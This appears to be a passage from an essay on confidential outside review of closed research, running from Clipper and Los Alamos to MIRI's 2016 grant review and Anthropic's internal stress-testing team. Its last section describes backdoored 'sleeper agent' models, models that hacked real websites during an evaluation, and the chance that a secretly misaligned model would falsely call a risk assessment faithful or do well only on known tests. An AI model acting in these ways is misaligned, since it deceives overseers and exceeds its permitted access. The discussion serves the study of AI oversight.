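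NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had known about this possibility and accepted it, because defeating the system took substantial time and trouble. Blaze considers a 16-bit search a very low barrier even for 1993. The public learned of the weakness from Blaze, and if NIST was right, insiders had decided on the public's behalf that it was tolerable.

The Skipjack panel hadn't approved this part of the system. NSA staff had briefed its members on the locked field, but the panel said openly that it was leaving the wider system for a later report because parts of it were still being designed. But someone who heard only that outside experts had approved the cipher could easily have thought they had approved Clipper too. Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* also describes attacks on the Clipper system.

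Blaze was fairly well protected for someone criticizing a product his employer sold. Some AT&T executives couldn't understand why a company researcher would publish such a paper, but managers at Bell Laboratories argued that their scientists' job was to tell the truth. Blaze also sent the NSA a copy before submitting the paper to a conference, and found the agency's staff good-natured about it.

In Blaze's view, Clipper would probably have failed even without this flaw. Criminals had little reason to buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap. A database of everyone's keys would be a tempting target, and Clipper required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free. Nobody needed a security clearance to make these objections. The Skipjack panel did its job competently, but the question it answered mattered less than whether the whole plan made sense.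 A closed AI group could make a similar mistake by asking outsiders to check its proofs when the main doubt is whether the proofs would be useful.

### The Lewis committee at Los Alamos

The Lewis committee reviewed a whole research programme while the laboratory was still being set up. In *Oversight committee formed as Lab begins research*, Seidel recounts that James Conant, a senior science administrator, persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, to appoint the committee. Conant assured Groves that scientists were used to such reviews.

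Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, led the committee. The other members were the industrial engineer Edwin Rose, the chemists Bright Wilson and Richard Tolman, and John Van Vleck, a theoretical physicist whose earlier work had helped lead to the creation of Los Alamos. They took part in the laboratory's planning conferences in April 1943, so they heard the scientists argue about the programme instead of hearing only a finished presentation. Notes from March, which Los Alamos National Laboratory later published, show that the director, Robert Oppenheimer, didn't want Groves or Conant at the conference. Staff may well have spoken more freely without them, although the reviewers would report to both.

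On 10 May the committee endorsed the physics and recommended two large changes. It wanted large-scale engineering to begin as soon as possible, whereas Los Alamos had planned to nearly finish its nuclear research first. It also wanted the laboratory to purify its own plutonium. The engineering alone would more than double the staff. The committee criticized the slow purchasing office in Los Angeles most harshly, and the project then set up offices in New York and Chicago.

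Outside expertise clearly helped. The scientists planned to set off the bomb by firing one piece of nuclear material into another with a gun, but a gun powerful enough seemed too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Rose pointed out that this gun didn't need to last, so it could be much lighter. John Manley, a physicist who helped plan the laboratory, later admitted that the scientists had expected to buy a suitable gun from the military.

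However, the committee's main recommendation came partly from Oppenheimer, who had argued in March for starting the engineering early. Tolman had then recommended Rose as a reviewer. The committee may have been useful largely because it gave Oppenheimer's argument enough weight to justify doubling the laboratory. A closed group's leader might want an outside review for the same reason, but sceptics are then likely to ask who suggested the reviewers.

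The reviewers did less to prepare Los Alamos for its biggest technical setback. In 1944, physicists found that plutonium made in reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for the gun method to work, so the laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium. Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion since spring 1943, at first with little official recognition. According to the Army history *Manhattan*, Groves found on visits to Los Alamos that some of the staff strongly preferred the gun method.

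The committee could hardly have predicted the problem, because nobody had yet measured enough reactor-made plutonium to find it. But Oppenheimer had let staff pursue several approaches within the committee's broad guidelines, so the laboratory had an alternative when the gun design failed. A group should be slow to shut down every project its reviewers find unpromising.

An earlier review gives another reason for caution. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how Lewis and three DuPont representatives compared methods of enriching uranium in late 1942. They ranked gaseous diffusion first and had reservations about the electromagnetic method, despite Ernest Lawrence's impassioned presentation in its favor. The electromagnetic plant went ahead anyway and produced the highly enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Gaseous diffusion became the main method after the war, so the reviewers'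 preference had some basis. But if Groves had dropped the electromagnetic method because of their doubts, the uranium bomb would probably have taken longer.

### Rival weapons laboratories

Since 1952 the US has had two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of its weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. A third, Sandia, designs the other components. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired a study of how the laboratories review their work, told Congress that scientists at first mostly reviewed the work of colleagues in their own laboratory. He said review between laboratories became much more common after Livermore's first three tests failed (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016).

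Rival laboratories give each other qualified, independent reviewers, which most closed groups lack. Their scientists have the security clearances to see a design and the expertise to understand it, but they didn't help create it and may enjoy finding a mistake in it. Their endorsement is worth a lot, like the hostile reviewer's in the worked example. A small AI group can't afford to create a rival, but two closed groups with different approaches could agree to review each other's agendas.

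Since 2003 the law has also required a red team with members from all three laboratories to examine each year's weapons assessments before the laboratory directors write to the President. The directors still decide how to use the red team's findings.

Peer review became more important after the US stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) called peer review "healthy and robust" at all three laboratories. But it found that Los Alamos and Livermore mostly lacked written guidance on when to hold a review, who should take part and what to do with the findings, and that Sandia had such guidance but used too few outside experts.

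The committee was more critical of the Reliable Replacement Warhead study, in which teams from the rival laboratories competed to design a new warhead. The teams produced innovative designs, but the organisers gave neither team's experts a chance to criticise the other's ideas or answer technical criticism before the final designs went to government. The committee thought this made the study less valuable, and it reported deep resentment within the laboratories.

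The National Academies' study was itself a confidential external review, with some of the usual compromises. Congress ordered it, but the agency responsible for the laboratories paid for it. All the committee members held security clearances, and they had direct and indirect dealings with the laboratories. The committee sent questions in advance, but according to the National Academies, each laboratory arranged the speakers and topics for its meeting. The committee's specific criticisms suggest that it did more than accept what it heard, though readers without clearances can't tell how much it missed.

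No one can now check the laboratories' judgments with a nuclear test. Before 1992, test results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions. Peercy told Congress that the two design laboratories' computer models now give different answers, and that the question is which one is right. Independent teams can reveal such a disagreement, but settling it may take an experiment.

### The biosecurity board's reversal on H5N1

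The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that people could misuse. In December 2011 it recommended withholding details from two papers on H5N1, by teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka. Both teams had altered the virus to spread more easily between mammals. After they revised their papers and supplied more data, the board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider the new versions (NSABB, 2012). It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's.

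Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had organised the meeting, that officials had designed the agenda and speaker list to produce the outcome that followed. He didn't accuse them of a sinister motive. Somebody leaked the letter. The fullest account is *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes.

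According to Osterholm, the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. Nobody who worked on front-line surveillance of the virus spoke about whether publication would help. Osterholm also called the classified security briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard. Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) reprints part of the letter, in which an unnamed flu virologist worries that their field had rushed to support full publication.

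*NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports the reply from NIH official Amy Patterson. She said staff had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting, and she could find no comments from Osterholm and no suggestions of other experts to invite. She also said that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization had covered surveillance, and that many members had found the security briefing thorough and helpful. Patterson argued that withholding details could make the US appear to be hiding health information from the countries most at risk.

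Patterson's argument about procedure is strong. A member who thinks an agenda is biased should say so before the meeting, although Osterholm maintained that they had tried to get other researchers invited. The reversal isn't suspicious in itself either, since reviewers should change their minds when they get better information, and Osterholm too voted to publish Kawaoka's paper. Patterson's response to the speakers' conflict of interest was that the board's own members were impartial experts. This is less convincing, because even impartial members depend on specialists for technical facts. Since the security briefing was classified, outsiders can't judge which description of it was fair.

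Osterholm criticised the NIH even though the flu research centre he ran received NIH money, so dependence on a funder doesn't always keep a reviewer quiet. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also dissented, said the letter raised very valid points.

Later events haven't settled who was right about publication. No known attack has used the published work, which fits the majority's view, but we would also expect years without a catastrophe if publication had created a small chance of one.

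Whatever officials intended, the dispute shows that whoever chooses the speakers can influence a review without choosing the reviewers. The Skipjack panel likewise learned about the NSA's testing from the NSA, and the weapons laboratories chose who would speak to the National Academies. A closed group should let its reviewers choose their own speakers and give them enough time to find some who disagree.

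### Reviews that stayed secret

We can't infer from these four cases how often confidential review works, because we don't know about the reviews that stayed secret. Suppose governments hold 100 such reviews and half of them miss a serious flaw. If 20 of the 50 good reviews eventually become public but only 2 of the 50 bad ones do, historians will see 22 reviews, count 20 successes, and put the success rate at 91% when it is 50%.

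The bias could also run the other way, because people are more likely to leak a quarrel than a routine success. Osterholm's letter was leaked, but if all the members had agreed on a bad decision, there would have been no letter to leak. So we can't be sure whether the public record makes confidential review look better or worse than it is.

It is also hard to tell what would have happened without a review. Oppenheimer might have started the engineering early anyway, and the NSA might have released an equally strong cipher if no outsider had seen it.

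As with research groups, announcing each review when it starts would help, because historians could at least count the ones they hadn't seen.

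## How outsiders reviewed MIRI's research agenda in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy organised an outside review of MIRI's research agenda while deciding how much money to give MIRI. The public record of the review is unusually full because Open Philanthropy published its conclusions, the names of its advisors and most of the reviews, and MIRI published its replies. MIRI hadn't yet adopted its policy of secrecy, so the reviewers had an easier job than they would have had with a closed group, but they still found it hard to judge whether the agenda was any good.

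### Who reviewed what

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to learn what an extra researcher would contribute. Older work might also have involved Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was by then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, it seems reasonable to give a very distant digit of pi a one in ten chance of being 7, but on the usual view the probability is either 0 or 1. The other result was a paper about HOL, a formal logic. Software that updates itself might need to check a proof that its new version is safe, but Gödel's theorems limit what a logical system can prove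 about itself. The paper presents tools for reasoning about programs that check proofs about other such programs, to any chosen depth.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four results MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous, served as external reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Finally, Dewey, the advisors and two senior colleagues met for a day to compare their impressions.

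Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the external reviewers whether the results were well argued, new, difficult and significant for understanding reasoning, but not whether they would reduce the risk from AI. The advisors had to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would make AI safer. This division was sensible because a professor can tell whether a theorem is new without having a view about AI risk.

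### The verdicts and the grant

Overall, the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarised its advisors' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would be much more productive.

The HOL paper was the main exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's external reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project straight away. One advisor thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather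 than by proving theorems.

Reviewers were much less keen on a paper about learning from results that arrive after long delays. Two external reviewers disagreed widely about how hard the work was. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write up a correct argument. The second reviewer also found several problems in the main proof but suspected they were fixable, and MIRI then published clarifications.

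The advisors generally didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI since 2016, which makes their judgment look better but doesn't show whether another agenda available at the time would have achieved more.

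Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but thought there was a case for any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million. It chose an amount that it thought would accurately signal its attitude.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the money for reasons other than the papers. It valued MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem of giving AI the right goals, wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and thought its own technical assessment might be wrong. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for its time, since senior staff had put in far more than charities usually do for such a review. A closed group might be more willing to cooperate if it knew it would receive some money whatever the verdict.

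The published criticism may have cost MIRI some donations. Its autumn 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248, about $160,000 short of the target. The critic Gregory Lewis suggested on MIRI's fundraising page that the review was one reason. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, thought donors might instead be expecting Open Philanthropy to take over the funding. Later donations made up the shortfall.

### MIRI predicted a poor reception

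Before seeing any reviews, MIRI warned that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes the forecasts that Beckstead had requested. The table gives the chances Soares assigned to external reviewers finding each paper bad, "meh" or good.

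| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |
| Probabilities that respect logical relationships | 20% | 60% | 20% | Uninteresting to one, not very impressive to the other |
| Learning from delayed results | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little that was new or useful |
| Optimal predictors (an unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Not published, but reviews overall were very mixed |

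The forecasts were roughly right about the two middle papers and too pessimistic about the HOL paper. Soares also said he would be surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and the problems in the delayed-results proof made that forecast at least partly wrong.

If MIRI's prediction was right, a poor verdict is as uninformative as an objection from someone appointed to object. But a group doing poor work could make the same prediction and be right. The HOL paper is also some evidence against the prediction, because it impressed a stranger who had only read it.

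It would have been more useful to ask Soares for two forecasts per paper, one assuming that MIRI had made real progress and one assuming that it hadn't. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the probability of progress is 0.5 before any review, and that a reviewer would call the work good 20% of the time if there was progress and 5% of the time if there wasn't. A review that doesn't call the work good then lowers the probability of progress only to 0.46, while one that does raises it to 0.8. With numbers like these, Open Philanthropy would have been right to learn little from the poor reviews of 2016 and more from a favorable one.

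### Competent reviewers and independent ones

Logical induction, the result MIRI thought was its best, received no external review. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential and hadn't written it up, so only Dewey and Christiano saw it, in a presentation. Both had previously worked with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy presumably chose them because they knew the subject and it trusted them. But because of the confidentiality request, the people least connected to MIRI never saw its strongest evidence.

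Among the advisors, Christiano had thought about the relevant topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. It might also reflect capture. We can't tell from one person's opinion which explanation is right, and both could be.

There are some signs that the reviews weren't simply a result of capture. One advisor who doubted that the problem behind the HOL paper would matter in practice cited Christiano's published view in support. Dewey, who had also worked with MIRI and studied the agenda closely, remained unconvinced.

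The advisors may also have been biased in the other direction. MIRI (2016) pointed out that all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a different research direction that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. People tend to think the problems they have chosen are the important ones. Christiano had reasons to lean either way, as a former collaborator and a co-author of that paper.

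The external academics were more independent but had less of the background needed to judge the agenda. One complained that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", then warned that this impression came from a careless look at two or three other papers. That reviewer could usefully point out that an algorithm was extremely slow, but could hardly judge whether speed mattered for MIRI's purpose. Soares replied that the aim was a theory of ideal reasoning and that practical algorithms could come later.

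Reviewers of a new agenda often face this trade-off, because the people who understand it best are usually its supporters, former collaborators or rivals. Open Philanthropy handled it fairly well by combining people with different likely biases and naming the advisors, so that readers could allow for their connections. A funder with more time could also pay an able outsider to study the agenda for several months, and record that person's opinion before the first meeting with the group and again at the end. If the outsider came to view the agenda more favourably, a sceptic could check whether the reasons were convincing.

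### What the paper reviews were supposed to show

After the grant, Soares and Lewis argued about the review on the fundraising page. According to Soares, MIRI and Open Philanthropy had misunderstood each other. MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that it didn't expect the reviews to be very informative, and Open Philanthropy thought this applied only to the external reviews. Soares had meant that the papers themselves revealed little about the quality of MIRI's work, and that even the advisors would need to talk to its researchers to see why the results mattered. MIRI was surprised when Open Philanthropy gave the advisors' reviews of the papers a lot of weight.

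The choice of papers added to the confusion, because MIRI saw the papers on logical relationships and delayed results as a single contribution, but reviewers assessed them separately. Each paper described a simple way to achieve one kind of good reasoning, and the interesting discovery was that the two methods didn't fit together. Soares agreed that neither paper was very compelling on its own. MIRI's researchers arrived at logical induction by trying to reconcile the two methods.

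Open Philanthropy also left out a paper on game theory. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good reception, a higher chance than he gave any of the papers that were reviewed. He said only that it didn't meet other criteria. Christiano had co-authored work in the same line of research, so Open Philanthropy may have excluded the paper partly to avoid a conflict of interest, which would have been a reasonable precaution.

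The reviewers had also been asked how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had argued beforehand that this was a poor measure of progress in AI safety. He thought the most useful ideas would have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves, and that the hard part was seeing and stating the problem clearly. Soares said that the delayed-results proof took less than a week, and that the impressive step was noticing which two abilities a theory of reasoning needed. Their argument is fair for new fields, but it also makes good work hard to distinguish from easy work that produces nothing useful.

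Lewis thought the simpler explanation was that MIRI had chosen the wrong problems or wasn't doing very good research. Lewis argued that MIRI could hardly have had a fairer hearing, and that if it couldn't persuade someone like Dewey after 100 hours, it had little hope of persuading the wider field.

Soares blamed some of those hours on bad communication. Dewey had asked which specific failures would occur if AI developers didn't understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer without explaining that MIRI mostly didn't choose problems that way. Halfway through, Dewey wrote a summary of what MIRI believed, which revealed many misunderstandings. A reviewer should probably write such a summary in the first week and let the group correct it, since this takes little time and doesn't require the reviewer to agree with anything.

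The papers also contained little about what the two sides disagreed on most. Soares was more pessimistic than the advisors about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. He expected these two differences to explain most of the disagreement over priorities. It would have made more sense to start with these assumptions and then ask which papers, if any, were relevant to them.

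### Dewey's assessment and the larger grant

In 2017 Dewey published a fuller assessment of the agenda, as a personal view. Dewey thought that if this research reached a high level of maturity and people did relatively little other safety work, there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help researchers build safe AI. Dewey lowered the estimate to around 10% when allowing for other approaches, particularly training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

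Dewey doubted the agenda partly because he could find no case in which researchers had used a complete formal theory of ideal reasoning to fix problems in a real AI system, and partly because the agenda had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He accepted that poor communication could explain some of this lack of support, but noted that the 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and had praised one of them. People who dismissed MIRI for social reasons, or who had misunderstood it, would probably have written cruder reviews.

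Dewey still wanted MIRI's work to continue at roughly its existing scale. Dewey thought that its staff were thoughtful and had a good record on AI risk, so putting the chance that they were right as low as 1% would be a mistake, and that few other funders would support the work. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of a draft, but Dewey published without a long series of revisions so that people outside this small circle could correct the errors. Soares then replied publicly.

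In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the earlier grant but less than the largest option Open Philanthropy had considered in 2016. One reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had since made other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The other was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

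Most of Open Philanthropy's advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. The new review made it more confident only that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. That can justify a grant if the possible benefit is large, but a donor who saw only the larger grant could easily think Open Philanthropy had concluded that the agenda would probably succeed.

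Open Philanthropy didn't report how many people it had asked for a review. With the invented rates used earlier, one enthusiast among ten independent reviewers of the same work would leave the probability of progress at 0.46, slightly below where it started. The comparison isn't exact, because logical induction was a new result that the 2016 external reviewers hadn't assessed. The reviewer's name and reasoning also weren't public, so outsiders had to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment of the quality of the most influential review.

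The increase also settled a $1,000 even-odds bet between Lewis and Carl Shulman over whether Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI would be more favourable. Lewis lost, and the money went to MIRI. A bet like this makes people commit to a prediction, but this one was about a funder's future opinion, not whether the research was useful.

Open Philanthropy wanted to provide only about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the money was conditional on MIRI raising the rest elsewhere, and that Open Philanthropy usually avoids making a group too dependent on it. This gives a group some freedom to ignore its main funder's opinion of its agenda, which protects it from the funder's mistakes but also lets it dismiss valid criticism.

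### No second review on the same scale

In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to do a more thorough reassessment two years later. Instead, it changed how it decided the size of MIRI's grants. MIRI (2019) reported that a small committee of Open Philanthropy's staff and trusted outside advisors now voted on the amount, and the grant was the average of their votes. Open Philanthropy (2019) recorded a two-year grant of $2,652,500 under this system. In a short note on a later grant of $7,703,750, Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before.

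Neither announcement described a new review of the research. The policy of nondisclosure by default that MIRI announced in 2018 is probably an important reason, since outside academics would have had few new results to read. Averaging votes can reduce the influence of one person's bias, but the group can't learn from an average what its critics objected to, and outsiders can't tell whether the committee members agreed.

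Comparable public reviews of a whole safety agenda seem rare, even from 2024 to 2026, when outside assessment of AI companies became more common. Those assessments have mostly covered the companies' models and risk reports.

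## Internal red teams at AI companies

An internal red team already knows the company's research and can run experiments on its models, whereas the people who reviewed MIRI's agenda in 2016 had to learn the research from papers and meetings. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. It has published criticism of one of the company's safety arguments, but there is little public evidence that it has changed what Anthropic works on.

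### The team's two jobs

Evan Hubinger announced the Anthropic team in January 2024, with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid as its other members. Its job is to look for ways Anthropic's plans for keeping its models safe could fail, and to demonstrate those failures in experiments. If the plans won't work, the team is supposed to convince Anthropic and the wider world that the company needs to change course. Hubinger added that a serious, sceptical search that found nothing very dangerous would provide some reassurance but no guarantee.

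Other staff run the routine tests that determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and the stress-testing team checks whether those tests and safeguards are good enough. Hubinger called the team a "second line of defense" in the October 2024 talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. Anthropic had just updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy that governs decisions about safeguards. Under the new version, staff wrote reports on what a model could do and any safeguards it needed. Internal teams commented on the reports, in a review that Hubinger's team was responsible for. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided what to do.

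The team had already done something similar before the release of Claude 3. Hubinger said in the interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that it had sent a report to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and will eventually control the board. Managers can't easily suppress criticism when the people above them also receive it.

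The team's other job is to study "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, as biologists give mice a disease to study it. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, especially from the largest models.

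An experiment like this can show that a safeguard fails, but not how likely the problem is to arise on its own. A colleague can accept the result and still think the danger is remote. The company may also keep adjusting its safeguards until they work only on the team's examples. Hubinger therefore expected to hold some examples back for later tests, so the team sometimes has to keep secrets from the colleagues it is trying to help.

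### The review of the 2025 pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial version of the risk report that its policy would require for more capable models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review, and METR wrote a separate one.

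The internal reviewers saw far more than an ordinary reader could. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, the speaker said the stress-testing team had all the information the report's authors had. The team checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. Anthropic (2025) also gave the team all the text it had cut from the public version and asked whether the cuts were appropriate.

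Ziegler and Hubinger agreed with the report that the risk was very low. However, they disagreed with some of its framing, doubted parts of its argument and evidence, and suggested improvements for future reports.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews and listed some of the improvements they thought necessary in an appendix. They didn't accept every concern, and thought more time would have resolved some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish without waiting for consensus. This was probably the right choice, because requiring everyone to agree before publication puts pressure on reviewers to give way.

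The exercise also led to some substantial changes. Bowman and colleagues revised their threat models, which are accounts of how an AI model might cause harm. Anthropic also changed how it trained its models, partly to make their written reasoning a more faithful guide to how they reach their answers. Bowman and colleagues credit these changes to the drafting process as well as to the two reviews. Their edits after sending out the main draft on 20 August mostly clarified it, so the larger changes may owe as much to writing the argument down as to the reviewers' comments.

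The two favourable verdicts were also not fully independent, because METR received an unredacted draft of the internal review. The draft could have helped METR see where to look, but it could also have influenced its conclusions. In future, outside reviewers could write a provisional verdict before they read the internal one.

### How the rules changed in 2026

Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and began publishing risk reports that cover all its deployed models. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was in force when the August report came out, requires a report every three to six months. Staff must ask for comprehensive internal feedback on each report, especially about weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback before they approve the report.

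The procedure doesn't specify which team must provide the feedback. In practice, the stress-testing team kept its role for at least part of 2026. It drafted a review of the February report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic shared with METR, and in April it had access to the redacted text of Anthropic's risk update on the model Mythos Preview. But this custom protects critics less than a rule would, because managers who dislike one team's criticism could ask a different team next time.

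The board and the Trust also receive the internal feedback, but normally only after the executives have approved the report. They can still object, though reversing a decision is harder than delaying one. The main exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. The board and the Trust must then approve the report themselves.

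Other rules make it easier for people outside the review team to object. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report possible violations of the policy anonymously, and don't have to go to the officer who runs it. Since April the Trust has been able to order an outside review. It hadn't done so when the August report appeared, although METR later reviewed one section of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

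Anthropic's company-wide report of February 2026 still contained a serious omission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors tested and rated models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it admitted that the report hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it corrected its risk rating for that period from very low to low.

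The stress-testing team specialises in models that misbehave, not in contractors' accounts, so it was not especially likely to find this. But the case shows that a reviewer can check every claim in a report and still miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another problem that Anthropic was slow to notice. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI, rather than its own critics, prompted it to look back through its records.

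### Claude reviews the risk assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a short section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

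Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

1. One section was more reassuring than the full record justified.
2. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
3. Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

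Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating from very low to low. Outsiders seldom learn of such disputes unless someone leaks them. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

Claude can search far more of a company's records in 24 minutes than a human reviewer could. Staff can easily check some of what it finds, such as whether the data mechanism failed, whatever they think of Claude's motives. Mowshowitz shared one of Claude's concerns, roughly that a company that knows which tests it will use may end up with models that do well on those tests without being safer. But no outsider could have made the criticism about the redacted incident.

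Claude's favourable verdict is much weaker evidence than its criticisms, because a secretly misaligned model would have a strong reason to call the assessment faithful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that Claude is seriously misaligned. If an aligned Claude would approve the draft 80% of the time and a misaligned one always would, approval raises the chance of misalignment to about 6%. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems can automate its research, because they might then be able to manipulate the analysis of the risks they pose.

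Anthropic's question was also narrow, since a draft can faithfully report everything the company knows and still draw the wrong conclusion. To test Claude's reliability even on this question, Anthropic could remove ten known incidents from a draft and count how many of the omissions Claude notices. If it noticed nine, readers could have some confidence that it would have reported most other omissions.

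### Between assigned and authentic dissent

Anthropic asks its stress-testing team to look for failures but does not require it to find any, so the team's warnings are themselves evidence. Some of its doubts also seem sincere. Before joining Anthropic, Hubinger did theoretical alignment research at MIRI and was already writing about how AI systems might go wrong.

In the laboratory studies of sincerity, people seemed to discount objections even from an advocate who believed them. Anthropic's researchers might similarly discount a warning from the stress-testing team because finding problems is the team's job. It would help if the team sometimes said clearly that a method had passed.

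Members of Anthropic's internal red team probably agree with the company about more basic matters. The company's policy rests partly on the argument that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and someone who rejects this argument is unlikely to want a job there. A member of the team can doubt every current safety technique and still think the company is right to build more powerful models. Outsiders have objected that Claude does more to speed up AI development than to make it safe, and a team assigned to test alignment techniques could do excellent work without ever addressing this objection.

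Employment also makes the team less independent. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers exclude organisations that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies, as well as anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic, so no employee could meet them. The team may also review safeguards that its own research helped to improve.

Readers can reasonably treat the team, then, somewhat like the friendly reviewer in the worked example, whose objections counted for much more than endorsements. If Ziegler and Hubinger had rejected the pilot report's conclusion, that would have been alarming. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, and their detailed criticisms are probably more useful than either verdict.

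### What would show that the team changed the agenda

An internal red team has changed the research agenda if the company drops a line of research, starts one it hadn't planned, or comes to think that a different problem matters most. Clearer wording in a report doesn't count. A new safeguard is better evidence of influence, but a company can add one without changing its research plan. The revised threat models from the pilot come closest to a change in agenda, because they changed which dangers the authors thought they had to rule out.

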